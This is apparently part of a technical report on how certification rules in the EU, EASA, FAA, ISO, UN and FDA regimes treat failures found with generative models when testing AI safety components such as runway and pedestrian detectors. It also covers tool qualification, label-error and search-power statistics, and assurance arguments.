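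When a search finds no failures, the result applies only to the generator, conditions and budget used. A team might report that two million images covered every listed combination of weather and lighting, and that the search found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses and no others. This is reasonable evidence that weaknesses as large as the planted ones are unlikely to remain in those conditions, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the road. To estimate that rate, the team needs to test the final version of the component on a separate random sample from service conditions, with the sample size fixed before anyone sees the results.

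## What certification rules now require

Authorities mostly approve whole products, such as vehicles or aircraft, so manufacturers submit evidence about a pedestrian detector or a runway detector as part of a much larger file. The rules for that file differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey laws and regulations, but they can usually depart from guidance and standards if they show another way of meeting the law. Drafts are not binding, but they indicate what an authority may ask for by the time a product now in development is ready. As of December 2026, most of the detailed technical rules for AI components are still guidance or drafts.

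### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of the binding laws. Its main technical duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI-based safety components of products among these systems, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

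Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and, before sale, test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must look for gaps in them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings.

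Generated failures help providers meet some of these duties much more than others. A confirmed failure mode is direct evidence of a foreseeable risk and may also reveal a gap in the data. A search could support the robustness claim by showing which changes in weather or lighting the component tolerates. To show that the component meets a probabilistic threshold, the provider would still need a random sample from service conditions or defensible weights for the generated cases.

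The act mentions synthetic data in its rules on bias detection, which let a provider process sensitive personal data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The articles on testing and robustness neither accept nor exclude generated test inputs. A provider who uses them would still have to record where the data came from and keep the test reports, so a team should save its prompts, latent vectors and rejected images from the start.

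In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

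The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the dates to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, which could easily happen. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

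Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard on robustness or data, each provider has to argue for its own interpretation of "sufficiently representative", and would also have to justify using a generator's output.

### Why the act does not directly cover cars and aircraft

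The AI Act's high-risk duties, including those on testing, data and robustness, apply directly to products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products listed in Section B, such as motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft, and the duties on testing, data and robustness are not among them.

The EU instead intends to introduce those duties through each sector's own law. When the Commission writes new vehicle or aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account. For aviation, the Digital Omnibus added this instruction to seven more articles of the basic aviation regulation, to fill gaps in the original list. The instruction is weaker than a duty to apply the requirements, and it leaves the sector's regulators to decide what a test of a runway detector should involve.

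The European Union also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers of industrial robots can use the ones written for the AI Act.

Another change that affects teams looking for failures concerns what counts as a safety component. Under the Omnibus's recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only for convenience or user assistance. The pedestrian detector of an emergency brake clearly qualifies, but a provider has some room to describe a borderline function as a convenience.

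If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Suppose a hospital-imaging company runs a search in 2029, finds a serious failure mode and retrains its detector. If the retraining counts as a significant change, the company would have to meet all of those duties. Medical-device law would still require it to deal with a known danger, but the exemption gives it a reason not to look for one.

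The Omnibus also provides for real-world testing of Section B products, supervised by the authorities for that sector. Such tests could help a team check whether a failure found with generated inputs also occurs with real ones.

### Aviation: one guidance document and two drafts

EASA is turning the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules. Its main guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), covers machine learning at two levels of automation. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by highlighting the runway on a pilot's display. At Level 2, it can make decisions or act automatically while a person supervises. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, where people have little or no chance to intervene in real time.

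EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive or detailed guidance. It can still affect a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how one product will meet a requirement. Issue 02 also applies part of its guidance to trial cases, including two close to the subject of this report, a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

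Issue 02 separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its learned component. For example, a landing system might have to work in any weather in which the airport is open, while its camera-based runway detector covers only clear days and hands over to other equipment in fog. A detector failure on a generated image of fog would lie outside the detector's ODD but inside the system's domain, so the engineers would have to show that the handover works. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes for specifying both domains in compliance with EASA's guidance.

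The core of Issue 02 is *learning assurance*, which replaces requirement-to-code tracing, a method that works poorly for trained networks. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with specification down the left side and verification up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned component, making a W. Developers set requirements for both the data and the component, then collect and prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. They then build and verify the version that will run on the aircraft, with an independent check of the data and the learning.

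Engineers could use generated failures at several points in this process. During data management, a failure mode can show that the data lack some condition. During verification, generated failures can test robustness, which in EASA's usage covers ordinary noise as well as unusual and even adversarial inputs. Engineers would have to search for failures again in the final version, because compressing a network to fit aircraft hardware can change its outputs.

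EASA proposed its first formal rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The notice responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September.

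The notice is generic, so it does not specify what an aircraft maker, an airport or an air traffic control provider has to do. EASA's terms of reference for the project leave that to a later step, which adapts the rules to each domain. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026, but EASA had not published it as of September. Until EASA finishes both steps, no AI-specific aviation rule specifies how to test a runway detector, and applicants have to agree a method with the agency case by case.

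EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Missed failure modes would be more serious at Level 3, since nobody may be there to notice that the runway detector has mistaken a motorway for a runway.

### What EASA expects to see

In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority might put to an applicant. Several bear directly on the work of finding failures:

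- Does the validation evidence cover "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions"?
- How does that evidence connect to the safety assessment?
- How did the applicant select and label the data, and are they representative?
- How will the operator detect falling performance or changes in the data after the system enters service?

Generated tests can clearly help answer the first question, because few airports have recordings of every abnormal condition. The second is harder to answer with a set of misclassified images. The safety assessment covers events such as "the system guides the aircraft to the wrong runway", so a team would have to show which detector failures lead to that event and which the rest of the system catches. Sequence-based tests are better suited to this than single images.

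The paper says that the amount of evidence should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It also suggests that a tool may need qualification if people rely on its output without checking it independently. This could apply to a generative model, although the paper does not mention generated or synthetic data.

The authority also has to judge whether the test data cover the ODD, and an applicant could offer DLR's bin counts as evidence.

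### MLEAP and the problem of measuring completeness

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting such requirements. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. The *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024) gives their opinions and does not commit EASA to anything.

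One of its tasks was to find out how to tell whether a data set is complete and representative, and how to handle corner cases, which are unusual in several conditions at once (edge cases are unusual in only one). The team identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, from how engineers design the ODD to label quality. It reviewed over 80 references, chose the methods that seemed usable, and tried them first on small data sets and then on aviation tasks.

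The aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Each example in the collision task consisted of a few numbers. Some methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but the experiments on speech did not.

No method could measure completeness or representativeness directly, because most were designed for something else. None could isolate the effect of a group of the factors, so an expert had to interpret every result. The consortium still found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods, but it concluded that no single tool is enough for any problem. An applicant today would therefore have to combine several partial measurements with expert judgement, and a certifier could reasonably disagree with that judgement.

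In its report, the MLEAP consortium bases the assessment on both the ODD and the trained model. Engineers use the ODD to specify in advance what the data must contain, and after training they use the model's behaviour to find out what the data lacked. A search like the one Maryam and colleagues ran fits the second step, because it starts from the component's mistakes and can reveal gaps in conditions that the data seemed to cover adequately.

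The consortium also sorts changes to an image by level: pixels, the image domain, single objects, whole scenes and sequences of events. These levels help describe what a generator has tested. A latent search on digits mostly covers the first few levels, *SeFaR* changes objects, and testing sequences requires a driving simulator. If a robustness claim is based only on blur and noise, most of these levels remain untested.

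### The American aviation regulator

In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is a plan for future work rather than a regulation or a detailed means of compliance. The FAA intends to proceed in small steps, start with lower-risk uses and rely on standards that industry groups develop. It also distinguishes AI that is fixed before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use, because testing before approval can establish much more about the first kind.

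Both regulators have been waiting for an industry standard from a joint group of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. EASA plans to use the group's progress, along with the MLEAP results, to complete its own guidance. The FAA roadmap gives applicants little guidance on generated failures. It contains no test for deciding when a generated image is good enough to count as evidence, so an applicant would have to propose one and persuade the agency to accept it.

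### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the road-vehicle standard that applies most closely to failures found with generative models. It covers hazards that arise from foreseeable misuse, or from a design that is inadequate even when every part works as designed. For example, a pedestrian detector may miss someone in low sun without malfunctioning. Engineers call the standard's subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software.

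The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to make hazardous scenarios rare enough, including those nobody has identified. Developers look for *triggering conditions*, features of a scenario that set off hazardous behaviour, such as glare that hides a pedestrian. They then change the design or restrict the ODD, and test again.

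A confirmed failure mode with a clear description needs only a link from the detector's error to a hazard on the road to count as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Finding one also moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group, which is the purpose of this part of the standard. Developers still need a separate argument about the scenarios that remain unknown. The standard accepts simulation as one way of testing and has no separate rules for images from generative models.

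ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and ISO 26262 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must later review. It covers safety requirements for AI components, their data sets, verification, monitoring in service, and the assurance argument that connects these. A developer would have to treat a set of generated test images like any other safety-related data set, by stating requirements for it and checking that it meets them.

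Both documents are voluntary, but carmakers tend to follow ISO standards because customers ask for them in contracts and a court may ask why a company ignored them.

### How UN and EU rules treat simulation

Type-approval rules are binding, and some set conditions for using simulation as evidence. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track, but they must show what the simulation tool is for, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how well its results agree with physical tests.

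The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, go into more detail. A manufacturer that relies on a virtual toolchain has to establish its credibility by addressing five properties. Applied to a generator, they would raise questions like these:

| Property | What the manufacturer must show | The question for a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do and what risks come with using it | Which conditions can it not produce? |
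| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Does the component fail on the same real and generated scenes? |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound | What was it trained on, and what does it add unasked? |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Can the testers recognise an invalid image? |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the vehicle's ODD and the assessment | Does it cover the weather, roads and cameras in the ODD? |

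Engineers wrote these criteria with conventional simulators in mind, and they can inspect those simulators' equations for tyres and brakes. The correctness criterion would be especially hard for a generator to meet, because few teams know exactly what went into Stable Diffusion's training data, and a supplier can replace an online model without telling its users. Accuracy is easier to test but may still be hard to achieve. The weak match that Rosenzweig and colleagues found in paired street scenes would be a poor basis for replacing physical tests.

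The credibility rules apply when a manufacturer wants to use simulated results as evidence of safety. If a team uses a generator only to find suspicious conditions and then reproduces them on a track, it can present the track tests instead, and the authority has much less reason to ask about the generator. This currently looks like the easiest way to get generated failures into a type-approval file.

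The EU regulation also mentions an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation for the market launch of such vehicles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about

$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30\ \text{million hours}$$

of representative driving without a death to support that figure at 95% confidence. One car driving day and night would take some 3,400 years. Manufacturers therefore have a strong motive to use simulation, and authorities have a good reason to be strict about it.

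UN Regulation No. 152 sets track tests for emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature in cars, including some tests with a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of the car. A system like SMIRK could pass these tests and still miss half-hidden people. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving systems, so manufacturers should check its status before they plan an approval.

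### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices and publishes nonbinding guidance on the evidence its reviewers expect. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the agency asks manufacturers of devices with AI software to describe where their data came from, keep test data independent of training data, and show how the device performs for relevant groups of patients.

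The main performance figures therefore need to come from data that represent the device's intended patients. Edited images could add cases that are rare in such data, like RadEdit's X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. A manufacturer could present results on these images as a separate stress test, but not as an estimate of how many real patients the detector would misdiagnose.

The FDA also has final guidance from 2023 on the credibility of computer models in submissions, but it applies to models built from physics or other known mechanisms and excludes machine learning. It could cover a simulated X-ray scanner but not a diffusion model trained on hospital images. A developer who generates X-rays with a diffusion model would have to discuss the evidence with the agency before submitting it.

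American rules are more helpful for repairs. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the device and how the company will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new submission for each change. The plan could include a new search for failures after each retraining and a test on previously unused real images.

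In the EU, medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so an AI device that needs an outside assessment must also meet the act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2028. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit a duty where the law covering a product already gives equivalent protection. Medical-device makers may therefore face fewer separate AI requirements than the act now contains.

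### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in law | Best use of generated failures | Treatment of generated or simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Identifying risks and data gaps; robustness tests | No specific rule for test inputs |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Data gaps; robustness | No rule in EASA's 2026 summary |
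| EASA NPA 2025-07 and proposed Issue 03 | Drafts when last reported | As for Issue 02 | As for Issue 02 |
| MLEAP report | Research | Feedback from the trained model | No single method is sufficient |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | By agreement with the FAA | No acceptance test |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Finding triggering conditions | Accepts simulation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Tests of the component and its data | General rules for data sets |
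| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Choosing scenarios for physical tests | Simulation must agree with physical tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Choosing scenarios for physical tests | Five credibility properties |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Issued as a draft, 2025 | Separate stress tests | Main results need representative patient data |
| FDA guidance on computer models | Final, not binding | Little for learned generators | Leaves out machine learning |

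## Requirements certification would still need for generated evidence

None of these rules includes a criterion for when an authority should accept a generated result as evidence. How strict the criterion must be depends on how the developer uses the result. A developer can use a generator to suggest tests, to supply test results, or to support a claim that few failures remain, and each use requires more proof about the generator than the one before.

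### How the burden of proof rises

When a team uses a generator only to suggest tests for a runway detector, it can repeat those tests with real inputs and submit the real results as evidence. A poor generator wastes the team's time, but it cannot make the detector look safer than it is unless someone treats a search that finds no failures as evidence of safety.

The generator needs more scrutiny if the team reports that the detector failed on 100 of 5,000 generated images, because the images themselves are now the evidence. Suppose 3% of them (150) carry the wrong answer. Correcting an answer can turn a failure into a success or the reverse, so the true number of failures could be anything from 0 to 250. For a measured failure rate $m$ and a label error rate $e$, the true rate $f$ on these images satisfies

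$$\max(0,\,m-e) \;\le\; f \;\le\; m+e,$$

which here means between 0% and 5%. The label error has to be much smaller than the failure rate for the result to mean anything. That is a demanding condition, since people confirmed the validity and label of only about a third of the misclassified images in the study by Maryam and colleagues.

A claim that few failures remain also depends on how the component handles images that the generator did not produce. The team has to show that the generator can produce images of the relevant conditions and that the search would have found failures in them. To state a failure rate, the team needs tests that represent service conditions.

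*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes several ways to accept an AI tool's output. A fixed program can check it, a statistical gate can accept it at a known error rate, or an authorised engineer can judge it. The statistical gate requires a fixed version of the tool, a steady supply of similar cases and trusted answers for comparison.

Tan tried the scheme on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft's wing. An AI-written program for the spar's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Some calculated stresses were low enough to pass, but the scheme gave no pass and sent the question to an engineer because there was inadequate planned evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough. A search that finds no failures should also go to an engineer instead of counting as a pass if nobody has shown that it could have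 found them.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Tool qualification means showing that a development or test tool is reliable enough for engineers to use its output. In aviation, DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, defines the process. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that verification tools may miss errors in the software but don't introduce them. These tools need qualification when an organisation relies on their output without fully checking it by hand.

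DO-178C assigns a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5. The TQL depends on what harm the tool could do and on how critical the software is, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would be minor.

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses its result to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
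| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A generator used only to find failures in a runway detector seems to belong in the last row. If the developer cites its results to justify fewer test flights, it moves up to the second. Adding its images to the training data brings it closer to the first row, because a flaw in the images could cause a flaw in the network used in flight. Engineers usually apply that row to tools such as code generators, so an applicant would have to agree with the authority on whether it applies here. In Issue 02, EASA already asks applicants to state how far they rely on the training environment and to qualify it accordingly.

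*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that uses formal methods to find software errors, lists what qualifying the program would require: a document stating its intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to keep developers on the qualified version. Each release that changes the program's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

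The first of those documents is the hardest to write for a generator. A requirement such as "produces realistic images of runways in rain" is as vague as "identify pedestrians", so a learned tool has the same specification problem that made the learned component hard to certify. Qualification at TQL-5 is still conceivable because it relies on testing the tool from the outside. The stricter levels also require evidence about how the developer built the tool, which a team that downloads a diffusion model will rarely have.

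### Tool classification for road vehicles

Part 8 of ISO 26262 classifies each use of a tool by tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce or hide an error in something safety-related, and TI1 if it could not. Tool error detection runs from TD1, where somebody would very probably prevent or catch the tool's mistake, to TD3, where probably nobody would. A TI2 tool with TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. TD2 leads to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3, and both require qualification.

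The standard accepts several kinds of qualification evidence: a record of successful use, an evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For a general-purpose image generator, only validation looks realistic, because few such models have a documented safety process and they have mostly been used to make pictures for people.

In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) classify a language-model tool that reviews software requirements at NVIDIA. They rate it TI2 because it can mask an error, and TD1 because the surrounding software checks its inputs and outputs, people make the decisions, and later activities may catch what it misses. They therefore expect TCL1. They also prohibit using the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

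The slides' TD1 rating seems well supported for false alarms, which an engineer can dismiss on reading them. It is less well supported for missed defects, because it relies on a later stage to find them, and the slides name late discovery as the danger common to every stage.

Standards bodies are drafting more specific rules for AI tools. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety applications, reported in June that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also reported that EUROCAE and SAE planned to publish their aviation standard at the end of 2026.

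### Why checking outputs does little for missed failures

In September 2026, EASA said that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. EASA also said that if the organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

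Checking every result works well for a generator that suggests tests. If a search returns 400 apparent failures, the team can label each one blind and compare it with real inputs. The labelling has to be blind because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Tan cites evidence that this automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

A missed failure, however, produces no output for anyone to verify. The team could check all 400 images perfectly and learn nothing about the four hundred and first, which the search never made. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the detector has a certain serious weakness, and let $\pi$ be the power of the search, the probability that it finds the weakness if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

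$$\Pr(\text{weakness} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-\pi)}{p\,(1-\pi) + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.5$ before the search, an empty result lowers it to 9% when the search has 90% power, but only to 41% when the search has 30% power. Verifying the outputs removes false alarms but does not change $\pi$. The team would have to search again by another method or measure the power of the first search to verify an empty result independently.

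The table from DO-178C has a related weakness. It treats missing an error as less serious than introducing one, which is reasonable for conventional software because reviews and requirement tracing may catch what a tool misses. Engineers learn much less from reviewing and tracing a neural network, so the safety argument depends more on the search for failures than TQL-5 was meant for.

### Candidate requirements and where they come from

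The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, contain the most detailed binding list of such requirements. Manufacturers must store every version of a simulation toolchain they use to produce certification data, and trace each output to the version and set-up that produced it. They must state the tool's scope and limits and justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones. For models with a random element, they must measure the variance and be able to repeat a run exactly. They must also explain why they trust anything an outside supplier provides.

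The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of these rules in March but left the simulation principles unchanged. A UN regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the UN's vehicle forum has since adopted its general framework for automated driving, which calls for credible simulation, track and road tests.

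In aviation, EASA's Issue 02 lets applicants use synthetic data to fill gaps. It says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. Every operation on the data should be reproducible, and applicants should keep the tools that transform the data under version control.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes generators whose only randomness comes from the starting vector, so that engineers can replay and audit the whole process.

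The table combines these sources with test results from earlier studies. "Inferred" marks a requirement that follows from those results rather than from a published rule or proposal.

| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A stated domain for the generator | A list of conditions it can and cannot produce, with checked samples of each | Binding for simulation in the EU vehicle rules; inferred for aviation |
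| Measured validity and label error | Blind human judgements of random images and, separately, of apparent failures | Guidance on labelling errors (EASA); known error rates proposed for AI outputs in general (Tan); the separate count is inferred |
| Power to find known faults | The share of planted weaknesses and withheld past failures that the search finds | Inferred |
| Independence from the component's training data | Records of what both models learned from; results from a second generator trained on other data | Guidance for the component's test set (EASA); inferred for the generator |
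| Fixed versions and seeds | Stored weights, code and random seeds; an exact rerun | Binding for simulation in the EU vehicle rules; guidance in aviation (EASA); replayable generators proposed (Dai and colleagues) |
| Traceable prompts and filters | A log from each ODD condition to its prompt, image, filter decision and result | Binding for simulation set-ups in the EU vehicle rules; keeping the rejected images is inferred |
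| Confirmation with real inputs | Recordings, staged scenes or paired tests, with a stated tolerance | Binding for simulation in the EU vehicle rules; guidance that test data should ideally be real (EASA) |
| Retesting after changes | New searches and unused test data after a change to the component; new checks of the generator after a change to it | DO-330 for qualified tools; guidance for the component (EASA) |

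The binding entries refer to simulation in general, so an authority would have to interpret them before applying them to an image generator. It would also have to set limits, such as a maximum rate of wrong labels. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, a team would need to judge about 300 images and find no errors. Judging only random images would be misleading because label errors can be concentrated among the apparent failures, as they were in the *DILLEMA* study.

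Power takes more work to demonstrate. To show, at the same confidence, that its search finds at least 95% of weaknesses like the planted ones, a team would have to plant 59 and find them all. Each planted weakness requires its own retrained copy of the component, so a regulator might reasonably accept a lower figure for less critical uses.

Fixing the random seed lets an assessor repeat a search, but the search may still miss many failures. The team should run it with several seeds and report the worst result along with the average. If ten runs find between 11 and 19 of 20 planted weaknesses, the result depends heavily on the seed, and the team could not have learned this from a single run.

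Retesting also uses up data, and EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor result may invalidate the test set. EASA asks for performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. A generator could help fill in missing pairs, but testing every pair might still have missed the minivans that classifiers mistook for snowplows, because that error came from a combination of colour, background and viewpoint.

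### An assurance argument for a runway network

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) provide a suitable case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA funded their work at GE, but the work does not represent FAA policy. After touchdown, a neural network like the one in the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and other equipment then steers. A failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume assurance level A, the most critical.

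The design has three units, each with its own camera, a filter that rejects images unlike the training data, and a copy of the network. Paul and colleagues argue for intent, correctness and innocuity, the three properties that Bloomfield and Rushby also use, and support each with premises that need evidence of their own. A simplified argument in this style could have the main claim that errors by the network will not steer the aircraft off the runway within the ODD. It would need at least these premises:

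| Premise | What generated failures can add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements and the ODD describe what the aircraft needs. | A condition that nobody listed, such as patches of snow beside the centre line | Whether other conditions are missing |
| 2. The training data cover the ODD. | Evidence of a particular gap | Whether the data match the mix of conditions in service |
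| 3. The network is accurate enough on separate test data. | Robustness results near the limits of the ODD | The failure rate in service |
| 4. The filter stops unsuitable images. | Examples that get through and lead to wrong answers | How to define "unsuitable" for every image |
| 5. The safety assessment lists all the ways the network can fail. | New entries for the list | Whether the list is complete |
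| 6. The rest of the system handles the remaining errors. | Sequences in which all three units fail together | How often this happens in service |

Generated failures are mostly evidence against these premises. One confirmed failure can show that premise 2 or 4 is false, and the developers can then repair the system and make the argument again. Generated evidence most strongly supports the robustness part of premise 3, provided the generator has met the requirements above.

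For example, the network's prediction loss in testing was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on images from the morning, the afternoon and overcast days. A search could identify which night scenes cause the high loss. The developers could then add training data or remove those scenes from the ODD. Either change would require new evidence for premise 3.

One of the report's requirements is that training data include all known, non-adversarial variations of the input that can affect the network's output. A search can reveal unknown variations, so each confirmed failure adds to what developers must cover, while developers who don't search take on no such extra obligation under this requirement.

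Generated sequences could matter most for Premise 6. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. If low sun misleads all three in the same way, they agree and the system announces nothing. If each unit is wrong on one image in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one image in a billion. If instead one image in 10,000 has glare that misleads all three, they fail together 100,000 times as often. A tester could render the same landing from all three camera positions and search for shared errors.

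The proposed design gives particular reason to do so because its three networks share training data. The training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, but two of the three planned cameras are on the nose and the left wing. Paul and colleagues present the three units only as a simple example of how to catch errors, and a real design could train each network differently.

They also list questions their argument does not yet answer, including how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to test whether data are representative. Generated failures do not settle either question, and rearranging the argument would not help. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives the case for a parking system's object detector separate branches for data, training and testing, and the same two questions would come up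 under data and testing.

### Whether a learned tool can vouch for a learned component

The main reason to doubt generated evidence comes from Bloomfield and Rushby. They distinguish a *dependability* perspective, in which assessors give learned parts as little credit as possible, from a *trustworthiness* perspective, in which assessors try to assure those parts directly. From the dependability perspective, a generator is another model whose behaviour nobody can derive from its design, so using it to justify trust in a detector makes the argument depend on two such models.

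The generator and the detector may also make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large, accurate models from different companies. Those figures may not apply to image generators and detectors, but models that learn from similar pictures could easily share gaps. Dai and colleagues add that standard generators tend to under-represent rare cases and are hard to certify.

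Dai and colleagues also quote the researcher Cummings, who considers generative AI too dangerous for safety-critical systems. That argument is mainly about models that control something, such as a weapon. It applies less strongly to a test generator, which doesn't control a vehicle and whose mistakes reach the public only if engineers act on them.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a language-model system for hazard analysis whose own rules forbid presenting its output as ready for certification.

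Supporters of generative tools reply that engineers can judge an output without trusting its source. Tan points out that a fixed checking program can decide whether a design meets a formal property, whoever or whatever produced it. However, a sound program can still check for the wrong property. Fraunhofer's *Generative AI as a gap filler* predicts that generative AI will speed up hazard analysis and test planning, as long as the results are reliable, traceable and continuously validated.

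For individual failures, the supporters have the better argument. If a detector misses a real pedestrian on a test track, it doesn't matter that the idea for the scene came from a diffusion model. Bloomfield and Rushby's position is compatible with this, because they see the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and recommend diversity and layers of defence where learned parts are unavoidable.

Doubters have a stronger case when a developer wants certification credit for a search that found no failures, because the search may have missed some. Using diverse tools can reduce this problem, but the developer has to measure how diverse they are. Suppose a diffusion model and a conventional simulator each miss 20 of 100 planted weaknesses. If their misses were independent, only about four weaknesses would escape both tools. If both miss the same 15, the second tool finds only five that the first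 missed, and treating the tools as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.
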